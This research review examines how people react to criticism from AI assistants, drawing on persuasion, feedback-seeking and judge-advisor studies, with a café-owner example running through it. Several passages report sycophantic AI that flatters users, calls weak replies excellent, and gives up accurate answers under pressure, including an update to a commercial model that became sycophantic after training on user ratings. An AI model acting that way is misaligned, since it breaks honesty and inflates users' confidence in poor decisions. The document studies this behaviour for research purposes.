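Guess and Coppock ran the experiment again with comparison groups. They randomly assigned each person to read one of several pairs of studies, drawn from some that found the death penalty reduces crime, some that found it increases crime and some that found no clear pattern. Replacing two studies against deterrence with two supporting it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both opponents and supporters of the death penalty.

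Opponents who had read one study on each side said that their belief in deterrence had fallen, but they ended up believing in it slightly more than opponents who had read two inconclusive studies. People can therefore be wrong about which way an argument has moved them. A café owner who says "that exercise made me more confident" may be wrong too. It would be better to ask owners for a probability before and after the exercise, and to compare their answers with those of owners who received no objections.

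Guess and Coppock also tested information about gun control on 2,122 Americans shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, and ran another experiment with videos about the minimum wage. Among people who supported a higher minimum wage, watching two videos against an increase, instead of one on each side, lowered the wage they favoured by $1.70 an hour. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, though only 11 were statistically significant. These effects are averages, and Guess and Coppock accept that some individuals could have moved the other way. The paper's *Errata* correct a table and several participant counts (to 1,169 for the minimum wage and 686 for the death penalty) without changing the conclusions.

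Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, corrected factual claims on 52 issues in experiments with more than 10,100 people, and found no correction that backfired. In an earlier stage of the project, a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had backfired, but according to Poynter (2016) the effect disappeared when the researchers worded the correction more simply. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found only a few people who became more extreme after reading mixed evidence. They argue that earlier work had grouped these people with others who started out neutral and then formed an opinion.

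In their experiments, Velez and Liu asked people for positions they cared deeply about, because a defender of the backfire effect could object that most people don't care enough about the minimum wage to defend their view of it. Short AI-written arguments against people's positions left their certainty unchanged or lowered it slightly. A passionate but civil paragraph reduced people's agreement with their own position by half a point on a seven-point scale and left their certainty unchanged.

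Arguments backfired only when they were hostile. When Velez and Liu had the model write attacks on what participants had said, with phrases like "absolutely absurd", people became more willing to defend their position in public and to make sacrifices for it. In a final experiment with 1,922 people, a hostile argument again made them more willing to make sacrifices for their position, but not more willing to defend it, while a civil argument made them less willing to defend it. AI assistants are usually polite, so such backfires should be uncommon in ordinary use, but they could matter for people who ask an assistant to be brutal about their plans.

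These results count against the idea that criticism from an AI makes people more confident merely because it is unwelcome. They are weaker evidence about people with moderate confidence, such as the café owner, who began at 70%, because participants in the first experiment began with an average certainty of 97 out of 100, which left almost no room for an increase. The experiments also show that people can treat arguments unfairly without becoming more confident. As a group, the participants who most often disparaged opposing arguments did not become more certain.

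### Holding out against a strong attack

Backfire experiments average over everyone who reads an argument, including the people it persuades. Tormala and Petty measured how confidence changes among people who, like the café owner, hear an objection and reject it.

*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer, 2023) describes two experiments from 2002 in which people argued against a message that opposed their views. In one, participants were told beforehand that the message contained either compelling or weak reasons. In the other, the reasons actually were compelling or weak. People's attitudes afterwards were similar in both conditions of each experiment, but those who had argued against a message that was strong, or that they believed was strong, were more certain of their attitudes.

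Resisting a message that seemed weak left certainty unchanged, and certainty rose only if people noticed that they had resisted. Tormala and Petty's explanation is *metacognitive*, or based on what people infer from observing their own thinking. People who see themselves resist good arguments conclude that their view must be well founded. Bayes' rule allows this inference when the view has survived a fair test. But in the experiment that changed only the message's description, the people who gained certainty had no better reasons for it, so their extra certainty came from that description.

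In later experiments, resisting a message made people more certain of their views when it came from an expert, but had no effect when it came from someone with little expertise. The increase occurred even when nobody had told participants to argue back. It appeared mainly when the situation encouraged people to think hard or when they were people who enjoy thinking. It is less clear whether people must actually think carefully or only believe that they have. Lindenberger, in a thesis at Queen's University in Canada, tried to separate the two and found no clear evidence for either, possibly because the manipulations were too weak.

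The added certainty can affect what people do next. *Meta Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion* summarises research finding that people who have withstood a credible attack are harder to persuade the next time and more likely to act on their view. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) argues that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude was already having, so it doesn't always entrench the attitude. Both accounts suggest that the café owner, whose attitude favours the branch, becomes more likely to sign the lease.

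### How people resist

People can resist an argument in several ways, only some of which involve answering it. Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002) tested five in *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*. The table shows how the café owner might use each one against the objection about the rent.

| Strategy | Example | Does it answer the objection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterarguing | "The rent is a tenth of what the branch will take" | Yes, if the figure is right |
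| Attitude bolstering | "My first café is full every morning" | No, but it gives a reason for the plan |
| Source derogation | "It doesn't know my customers" | No |
| Negative affect | Getting annoyed with the assistant | No |
| Asserting confidence | "Nothing will talk me out of this" | No |

According to Blankenship and colleagues, a 2003 study by Jacks and Cameron found that people use counterarguing and bolstering more often than source derogation. Blankenship and colleagues therefore compared those two. They gave 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients three arguments against the tests, described as either the strongest or the weakest available. The students wrote down their thoughts, which a computer appeared to analyse. Everyone scored 9 out of 10, but half were told that they had refuted the message very well and the other half that they had strongly supported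 their own opinion.

A second experiment repeated this with 287 students and a proposal that students should work for their university. The table gives average certainty on a scale from 1 to 9.

| What the computer praised | Experiment | Arguments described as weak | Arguments described as strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuting the message | Drug tests | 6.12 | 7.01 |
| Refuting the message | University work | 6.38 | 6.93 |
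| Supporting one's own opinion | Drug tests | 6.66 | 6.53 |
| Supporting one's own opinion | University work | 6.62 | 6.58 |

The described strength of the arguments made a difference only among students who believed they had refuted them. In the second experiment, those who thought they had refuted strong arguments also felt they knew more about the proposal and were more willing to argue about it in public, although every student had read the same text.

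The effects were modest, about half a standard deviation in the first experiment and, going by the reported averages, a third in the second. There was no control group that read nothing, so the gap could come partly from students losing certainty because they thought they had beaten only weak arguments. The scale also combines *clarity*, how sure people are of what their attitude is, with *correctness*, how sure they are that it is the right one. In an exploratory analysis of the second experiment, the effect appeared in clarity but not in correctness.

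This distinction matters for overconfidence because the owner's 87% is a claim about whether the branch will succeed, which is closer to correctness than to clarity. If resisting objections mostly makes people clearer about what they want, the owner could become more determined to open the branch without thinking it more likely to succeed. Neither kind of certainty is a probability, so researchers could not check either one for calibration.

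### What this predicts for an AI critic

If these results carry over to AI, users who reject objections from an assistant they regard as an expert could become more certain of their views. Several of the conditions for this effect seem likely to hold. Assistants write fluent, detailed criticism that can look strong even when it isn't, and people who ask for criticism of an important plan may well think carefully about the reply.

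Expertise also makes an objection more persuasive, which has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 café owners, all starting at 70% confidence, hear an objection from a critic they consider a novice. Eighty reject it and stay at 70%, while twenty accept it and drop to 50%, for an average of 66%. Now suppose an expert raises the same objection. Fifty owners accept it and drop to 40%, while fifty reject it and rise to 80%. Half the owners are now more confident than when they started, but the average falls to 60%. If an experiment reported only the average, the expert would seem to have restrained the group more than the novice did, and the rise in confidence would be hidden. Some of the fifty who rejected the expert's objection may have had good reasons to do so, and their extra confidence could be justified.

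The café owner doesn't fit the prediction very well. "It doesn't know my customers" is source derogation, and Tormala and Petty found that resisting an inexpert source doesn't make people more certain of their views. The owner could still gain confidence by treating the assistant as an expert when it found only small faults in the name and the hours, and as ignorant when it brought up the rent. The experiments with one message from one source gave people little chance to switch like this.

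Chatbots probably also give users something like the fake score in Blankenship and colleagues' experiments. If an owner typed a weak reply about the rent, a sycophantic assistant might call it an excellent point that resolves the concern. Like the students, the owner would then have been told by a computer that they had refuted a strong objection. Because every student received the same high score, the experiments can't show how much of the students' certainty came from the praise.

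An assistant that assessed the reply honestly might have the opposite effect. People who try and fail to refute an argument sometimes keep their view but hold it with less confidence. Those who change their minds after arguing back are sometimes more confident in the new view, perhaps because they know they looked for a flaw in the argument and didn't find one.

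## Research on how people seek and weigh feedback

Unlike participants in persuasion experiments, who read arguments they hadn't asked for, the café owner requested the criticism. Organisational psychologists have studied why people ask for feedback since 1983, when Ashford and Cummings described employees as active seekers of it. Until then, researchers had concentrated on what supervisors tell employees in annual reviews, according to *Recent Developments in Feedback-Seeking Literature* (Ashford, De Stobbeleir and Nujella, 2016). Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) noted in *Driving Mechanisms and Impact Effects of Artificial Intelligence Feedback-Seeking Behavior* that the field still assumed people seek feedback from bosses and colleagues. Much of what follows therefore comes from research on human critics.

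### Why people ask

In *Reflections on the looking glass*, Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle (2003) sort the reasons for seeking feedback into three motives: reaching a goal (*instrumental*), protecting one's self-esteem (*ego*), and protecting or improving how one looks to others (*image*). These motives can conflict. A café owner who wants a branch to succeed should ask about the rent, but may prefer not to, either to protect their self-esteem or because they worry about how the question would look to an investor.

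In *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, Ashford and Northcraft (1992) tested the image motive by having 67 students play a manager answering ten memos, with the option of requesting feedback after each. Students working alone asked 6.5 times on average. Those with two observers in the room asked 4.8 times if the observers were supposedly not judging them, and 3.8 times if they were. The observers could see the requests but not the feedback, so the students were reluctant to be seen asking, whatever the feedback said. Their fear may have been partly misplaced, because when 312 college staff read about a colleague in a second study, asking for feedback improved their impression of him if he had a superior record.

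Asking a machine in private removes most of the risk of looking bad. In two early experiments, people sought more feedback from a computer than from a person (Ang, Straub and colleagues, 1991, *Effects of Information Technology on Feedback Seeking*; Kluger and Adler, 1993, *Person-Versus Computer-Mediated Feedback*). Chatbots seem to have the same appeal. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had used a chatbot for a week were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Hu and Li (2026), in *AI feedback-seeking and learning engagement in art education*, surveyed 315 students and found that those who feared negative evaluation tended to avoid asking people for help, and that those who avoided asking people tended to ask AI more. The survey can't establish cause, but in experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), reported in *Judged by Humans, Comforted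 by Machines*, participants feared negative evaluation less after support from an AI than after support from a human. That support was comfort after a minor slight, not criticism.

Asking for more feedback doesn't guarantee that people learn more. In the experiment by Ang and her co-authors, the amount of feedback people requested had no significant relationship with their performance. MIT Media Lab's *Same Feedback, Different Source* describes an experiment with 148 people who rated AI feedback as highly useful but put less effort into their work than people who believed a human was present. Privacy may also make it easier to dismiss an objection. The owner would probably have had to say something about the rent if a business partner had read the same list.

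However, an audience can make people less willing to take AI advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers adopted fewer recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, and they performed worse. People may reject good suggestions to avoid looking dependent on a machine.

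People still want to protect their egos when feedback comes from an AI, since criticism can hurt even when nobody else sees it. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 772 people in China and the United States. Negative feedback from an AI caused less shame than the same kind of feedback from a boss, but did more damage to people's belief in their own competence. The researchers attribute this to the AI's apparent objectivity. If they are right, someone hurt by an AI's criticism has a good motive to decide that the AI is unreliable.

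### Flattering feedback and familiar feedback

*Self-enhancement* is the wish to see oneself in a good light, which would lead people to dismiss unflattering objections. The psychologist William Swann proposed a different motive, *self-verification*, the wish for feedback that confirms what one already believes about oneself, good or bad. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 1992, many people with a low opinion of themselves chose to interact with someone who shared that opinion rather than someone who thought well of them.

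Most people think fairly well of themselves, so the two motives usually favour dismissing the same objections. They come apart when someone has a negative self-view. Suppose the café owner is convinced that they are hopeless with money and plans to hire a finance manager for the new branch. The assistant raises two objections:

| Objection | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
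| "Running two sets of accounts will be beyond you" | Dismiss | Accept |
| "You don't need the finance manager, because you handle money well" | Accept | Dismiss |

Swann and his colleagues also suggested that people have an honest reason to prefer familiar feedback, because someone who contradicts what we know about ourselves from long experience is probably a poor judge of us. Markant (2025), in *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources*, turns this into a Bayesian model. The source is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and as likely to be wrong as right. Each time it gives feedback, the person updates their beliefs about both themselves and the source.

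Markant's model is about personal traits, but it works for any belief. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that the branch can afford the rent and thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is reliable. The assistant disagrees about the rent. A reliable assistant would do that only if the owner were wrong, which the owner considers 10% likely, while an unreliable one would do it half the time. The chance that the assistant is reliable therefore becomes

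0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

and the owner's belief about the rent falls only to 75%. If the assistant instead criticises the café's name, which the owner is just 60% sure about, its chance of being reliable falls to 44% and the owner's belief that the name is good falls to 33%. The owner gives up the weak belief and blames the critic for contradicting the strong one, without wanting either to be true.

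Markant tested the model by telling 156 people that an AI would predict their personality from their answers to interview questions, but the predictions were scripted to match or contradict how people had rated themselves. After the AI contradicted them, people thought it less reliable and were less interested in further predictions. The drop in perceived reliability was larger for central traits, such as being friendly or respectful, than for peripheral ones, such as being eager or poised.

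Self-enhancement may still have played a part. Participants were more interested in hearing about positive traits than negative ones, and because most of them had rated themselves favourably, the confirming feedback was usually also the flattering feedback. Markant accepts that the experiment can't fully separate the two. The predictions also came without reasons, so participants had little to judge them by except whether they agreed.

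The source-doubt account makes two predictions that the self-enhancement account doesn't. It predicts that people will be more open to contradiction from an expert, and Markant cites a 2022 study by Szumowska and colleagues that found this. It also predicts that people will trust a source less on other subjects once it has contradicted a firm belief. For example, an owner who rejects the rent objection because the assistant seems ignorant would also become more doubtful about its advice on the name.

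Doubts about feedback can also shape people's beliefs about its source. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers rated feedback without knowing who had written it, then guessed the source. Feedback they attributed to an AI got an average acceptance score of 6.9, compared with 8.5 for feedback they attributed to an expert. Yet feedback written by an AI scored 8.3, slightly above the experts' 8.0. Prejudice against AI could explain the lower scores for feedback attributed to it, but so could a tendency to assume that disappointing feedback came from an AI.

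### Good news and bad news about ability

Economists have studied how people respond to news about their own ability, using experiments that let researchers calculate what an unbiased person would conclude. Eil and Rao (2011) told participants whether they ranked above or below randomly chosen members of their group in intelligence or attractiveness. After good news, people revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence and became averse to learning more. In a neutral comparison task, the direction of the news made no difference.

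Möbius, Niederle and colleagues gave students a series of signals, each with a 75% chance of being correct, about whether they had scored in the top half on an IQ quiz. The students revised their beliefs too little overall, but more after good news than after bad. Both biases were much weaker when the question didn't concern the students' own ability.

An asymmetry like this can turn balanced feedback into overconfidence. A good signal and a bad signal of the same strength should cancel out. But if someone starts at 50%, gives the good signal its full likelihood ratio of 3, and gives the bad one only half its weight (on the log scale used in Thaler's formula), they end up at 63%. The café owner asked only for objections, so the asymmetry could raise their confidence only if they found good news in the exercise, such as having survived criticism.

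Other researchers have not consistently found the asymmetry. Ertac (2011) and Coutts (2019) found that people gave more weight to bad news than to good news. Coutts also found similar updating on questions where neither answer was good or bad news for the participants, so an asymmetry alone is not enough to show motivated reasoning. These experiments are therefore a weak basis for the case for selective uptake.

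Memory may matter more than the first reaction. Zimmermann (2020) found that negative feedback on an intelligence test changed people's beliefs at first, but the effect had faded a month later, while the effect of positive feedback lasted. People also recalled the negative feedback less well. An owner might therefore take the rent seriously when the assistant brings it up but have largely forgotten it by the time they sign the lease.

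### How people weigh advice

In a *judge-advisor* study, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then revises. Researchers measure the weight of the advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the owner expects the branch to take $1,000 a day, the assistant suggests $600, and the owner settles on $880. The owner has moved $120 of the $400 between the two estimates, so the advice has a weight of 30%. Weights of about that size are common, even though moving halfway would usually be more accurate when the adviser is as well informed as the participant. Average weights can mislead, because people often choose one estimate or the other instead of compromising, as Soll and Larrick (2009) found.

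Advice can also make people more confident in an estimate without changing it. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people became more confident when advice was close to their own estimate. This effect shrank and then disappeared as the advice moved further from the estimate. Some extra confidence is reasonable if the adviser reached the same answer independently. But in a 2009 study by Yaniv and colleagues, people also gained confidence when redundant opinions agreed, and they were more confident in less accurate judgments.

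Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, looked at whether people notice how strongly an adviser agrees or disagrees. Participants judged whether each of 175 properties was on the market for more or less than a stated price, and bet between 1 and 60 cents on each judgment. They then saw what they believed were a partner's judgment and bet, and could change their own bet. An algorithm had chosen these responses so that the partner agreed with the participant half the time.

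Participants raised their bets by 7.9 cents on average when the partner agreed and lowered them by 3.6 cents when the partner disagreed. A larger bet from an agreeing partner led participants to bet more (a correlation of 0.27), but the size of a disagreeing partner's bet made no detectable difference (0.05). A second sample showed the same pattern.

This is better described as confirmation bias than motivated reasoning, since people had little reason to care whether a stranger's house cost more than a million dollars. The result is also worrying for AI feedback. An assistant that wants the owner to take the rent more seriously than the name would naturally state the rent objection more forcefully, but people may overlook that force when they disagree. However, the partner gave no reasons, and a strong argument might persuade people even when a large bet doesn't.

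Participants remembered the partner's bets equally well whether or not the partner had agreed, so they had taken in the information but not used it. Brain imaging studies differ on how this happens. Kappes and colleagues found that activity in a region involved in monitoring errors tracked the partner's bet less closely after disagreement. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) found in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* that when people were highly confident in a decision, their brains stopped processing evidence against it. However, *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* reports that the brain encoded contradicting evidence precisely, but that this evidence then had little influence on what people did. The last result is the most hopeful for designing a remedy, because people can still deliberately use information they have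 registered.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with an AI adviser. They gave 81 people a description of a patient and asked them to choose among three diagnoses and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. A scripted AI voice then agreed or disagreed, and the participants answered again. Agreement raised confidence by 0.96 points, while disagreement lowered it by 0.09.

That small average combines two groups whose confidence moved in opposite directions. People switched diagnosis in 46% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than in the old one (up 0.24 points). Those who kept their diagnosis became less confident (down 0.36). So people readily accepted contradiction, and those who resisted it did not gain confidence, as people in Tormala and Petty's experiments did when they noticed themselves resisting a strong message.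 But these were laypeople judging someone else's symptoms, and they had little basis for arguing back, while the café owner has more knowledge and much more to lose.

### One message or a list

Almost all of these experiments present one piece of feedback at a time, or several pieces that all point the same way. Participants in Markant's experiment saw four predictions, but the AI either confirmed or contradicted all four. Kappes and his co-authors gave people 175 opinions, each about a different property. An assistant's list, by contrast, mixes trivial and serious objections to the same plan, and the user can choose among them.

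Markant's model suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the owner is 60% sure of the name and 90% sure of the rent, and the assistant criticises both, starting with the name. The owner's belief in the name falls to 33%, so they change it. The rent objection then makes the assistant look unreliable, and the owner remains 78% sure that the rent is affordable. The model therefore reproduces the café owner's behaviour without assuming that the owner wants the branch to succeed.

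It still contains a mistake. Once the owner decides that the assistant is unreliable, they should reconsider its advice about the name, which would return their belief in the name to 52%. The model omits this step because it assumes that people update on one objection at a time and don't revisit earlier ones.

If the assistant raises the rent first, the model predicts that the owner will already distrust the assistant when it raises the name, and will be about as likely to keep the name as to change it. An owner who accepts only the harmless objections should change the name in either order. An experiment that shuffled the objections could therefore help distinguish doubt about the source from selective uptake, which experiments with a single message cannot do.

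## Experiments comparing AI that agrees with AI that disagrees

Several research teams have had an AI agree with some people and disagree with others, and then compared their confidence. In one such experiment, Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026, *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*) asked 482 US adults to take a side in a personal dilemma, then gave them an AI that either agreed or disagreed. Agreement raised people's confidence, but disagreement did not significantly lower it.

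An imbalance like this could make people overconfident even if the AI were no better than chance. Suppose agreement raises confidence by ten points and disagreement doesn't lower it. An owner who asks about ten decisions and gets agreement on a random five would gain an average of five points per decision without learning anything.

Participants also thought the AI seemed more machine-like when it disagreed. That might look like the reason they held on to their confidence, since "it's only a machine" is an easy way to dismiss an objection. But when Röthlingshöfer and colleagues varied machine-likeness directly, it made no detectable difference. Their self-diagnosis experiment used two voices, one with audible breaths and hesitations and one that was flat and synthetic. People found the first voice warmer and more trustworthy, yet both voices had about the same influence on their diagnoses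 and their confidence. So people may call an AI machine-like because it has disagreed with them, and not the other way round. (Both voices still sounded fairly artificial, so a more convincing human voice might have had an effect.)

IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments in which people whose expectations had been met tended to dismiss an AI's contradictory suggestions, often assuming it was malfunctioning. When something unexpected had already happened, people instead stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own. If this carries over to business plans, the café owner might take the rent objection more seriously after a bad month than after a good one.

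### When people change their minds

Disagreement from the AI barely lowered average confidence in the self-diagnosis experiment, but it often changed people's answers. Over 648 trials, participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when the AI confirmed it. They also took longer to decide after a contradiction (6.0 seconds on average, compared with 2.7 after a confirmation), so they weren't ignoring it.

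Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the much larger effect of agreement on confidence as confirmation bias. They argue that someone equally sensitive to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gain after a confirmation. But that isn't true if people can switch to a different answer. Suppose someone thinks diagnosis A is 50% likely and B and C are 25% likely each, and that the AI names the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 15% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if the AI names A, the probability of A rises to 82%. If the AI names B, A falls to 26% and B rises to 61%. An unbiased person would then switch to B and be more confident in it than they had been in A. Their confidence in their chosen answer would rise whichever diagnosis the AI named, and it would rise more after agreement.

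The people who kept their diagnosis are a better test. Someone who begins 80% sure of A, with B and C at 10% each, should go up to 95% if the AI agrees and down to 59% if it doesn't, so the fall should be larger than the rise. In the experiment, people who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted them lost only about a third of a point of confidence, while agreement raised confidence by almost a point. This looks more like bias, but it isn't conclusive. The people who trusted the AI least were probably the most likely to keep their diagnosis, and they had good reason to lose less confidence.

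The researchers did not score the diagnoses as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people were right to switch. Agreement can do harm when the person and the AI are both wrong. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and others in which an AI repeated pathologists' mistaken estimates of how much of a tissue sample was tumour. The pathologists became more attached to their mistakes, despite their expertise.

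### Disagreement sometimes lowers confidence

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that flattering chatbots made people more certain in the political experiments from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, while disagreeable chatbots made them less certain and less extreme. In the third experiment, the flattering chatbots affected certainty mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed them mainly for the validation. An assistant that gives both sides might therefore be able to stay friendly without inflating anyone's confidence.

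*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested an AI that was more candid than contrarian. It compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no special instructions. Each of 200 people discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version. People who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who talked to the baseline, but about as likely to change them.

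*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their perspectives than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. This suggests that challenge lowered certainty more than flattery raised it, roughly the reverse of what Atamer and colleagues found. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, which is evidence against the idea that each flattering conversation adds to the effect of the last.

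The results may be mixed because the experiments differed in how much the AI argued. Participants in the self-diagnosis experiment heard two or three scripted sentences, while those in Naveed and Fain's study could exchange up to seven messages with an AI that replied to what they wrote. A person can dismiss a bare verdict more easily than an argument that responds to what they said. No one seems to have tested this by varying only the length of the exchange.

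### Does having a stake matter?

Disagreement from the AI seems to have had little effect in the personal dilemmas, but in the self-diagnosis task it changed people's answers almost half the time. A natural explanation is that people care about personal dilemmas and don't much care which illness an imaginary patient has.

The two experiments may differ less than they seem to, because the 45.7% measures choice while the result for personal dilemmas measures confidence. On average confidence, they agree. An imbalance between agreement and disagreement also appeared in the older study of betting on house prices, where people had no stake in the answer beyond a few cents.

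Laypeople also had more reason to defer to the AI about illness than about a personal dilemma, which may have no expert answer. The café owner's question about rent falls between the two, since an assistant may know what cafés usually pay but not what this branch would earn. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues say a personal stake could have opposite effects. People might cling harder to a diagnosis they hope for or fear, or they might trust their own bodies over generic advice.

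The best available evidence on the consequences of sycophantic AI comes from research on interpersonal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Users also became more convinced that they were right, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

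An earlier version of the paper, with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments. In one, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict in which most human judges had blamed the main character. They then read an AI's reply, which either supported the character or sided with the judges, and answered as if they were the character. In the other, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives.

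| Sycophantic AI compared with the other AI (scale of 1 to 7) | Imaginary conflict | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Whether the AI was sycophantic therefore made about half as much difference to people's sense of being right when the conflict was their own as when it was an imaginary character's. The percentages in the paper imply that people who discussed their own conflict with the non-sycophantic AI rated themselves at about 4.2 for being in the right, while people answering for the imaginary character gave about 3.3. We'd expect this if having a stake makes people harder to criticise. But the two sets of conflicts differed. The researchers had asked people to recall ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, in which many of them may really have been in the right.

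The experiments also compared two AIs, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the non-sycophantic AI making people more self-critical.

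A cleaner test would give the same objection about a plan to its owner and to an equally knowledgeable person with no stake in it. If only the owner resisted the objection, the owner's stake would be the likely cause.

### Changing sides and changing by degrees

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures. *Belief switch* is whether a person changes sides after reading the AI's response. *Belief shift* is how far the strength of their belief moves towards or away from the AI's position. The paper uses both because an experiment that recorded only switches would miss the café owner who still plans to open the branch but now has doubts. From these measures it defines five patterns, which the table applies to an owner who begins 70% sure that the rent is affordable.

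| Pattern | Assistant's verdict on the rent | Owner's belief that it is affordable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip | Too high | 70% → 40% |
| Weakening | Too high | 70% → 60% |
| Reinforcement | Affordable | 70% → 80% |
| Unchanged | Either | 70% → 70% |
| Deviation | Too high | 70% → 80% |

Only the flip counts as a switch. Deviation means moving against the AI, so it would also include an owner who became less sure that the rent was affordable after the assistant said it was.

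Wu and colleagues asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and matters of opinion by moving a slider from 0% to 100%. Participants could not choose the neutral midpoint. They then read an AI response and moved the slider again. The responses varied in detail (the number of facts, statistics and cited sources) and in how confident they sounded, from hesitant wording such as "might" to highly confident wording such as "clearly".

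Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people change sides. To get the owner to reconsider the rent, an assistant might therefore do better to give figures in a measured tone than to state flatly that the branch will fail.

A surprisingly large number of responses were deviations, in which people moved against the AI. Wu and colleagues also asked participants which side the AI was on, and those who deviated had often misread its position. Their responses are therefore not necessarily evidence of the backfire effect, which persuasion researchers have had trouble finding. Deviations were also more common when the AI sounded unsure. For example, a café owner who reads "rents there can be high, though some cafés manage" might take it as encouragement. Researchers should check that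 a person recognised an objection before concluding that they rejected it.

The slider also measures different things in the two tasks. For factual claims, it measures confidence as a probability. For opinions, it measures how strongly someone agrees, which is closer to how extreme their view is.

### People prefer assistants that agree with them

Users can also avoid unwelcome objections by choosing an assistant that objects less often. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or an ordinary popular model. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further.

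Hall and Hart treat the longer replies as a sign of deeper thinking, but people may also have written more to defend themselves. Someone whose view is under attack has more to write than someone who has just heard that their feelings make sense. The experiment measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions.

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Naveed and Fain's results fit with this. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the baseline. But they didn't rate the two sycophantic versions any higher than the baseline, which was already fairly sycophantic. The table gives three versions' results on two automated tests, which measured how often the model agreed with a user's stated opinion and how accurate it was when a user kept pressing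 it to change its answer.

| Version | Agreed with the user | Accurate under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Ordinary assistants may already be about as agreeable as most people want, so extra flattery doesn't raise approval but candour lowers it. Yet when an international survey by Coelho and Hale, cited by Naveed and Fain, asked people what they expected from AI, they mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. People could want truthfulness and still prefer agreeable AI if they mistake agreement for accuracy. Participants in the political experiments mostly saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and in both of the conflict experiments described above, people rated the sycophantic AI's replies as 9% better.

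People differ in whether they prefer a sycophantic AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This was well above the one-third expected by chance, but almost half wanted something else. People who picked the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. The choice might reasonably depend on what someone needs, such as comfort after a bad day or advice before signing a lease.

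Preferences like these can affect how companies train their models. Lee recounts a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which human raters and the automated systems trained to imitate them both favoured answers that matched the user's opinion. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. An owner who gives a thumbs-down to the objection about the rent may therefore make other people slightly less likely to hear a similar one.

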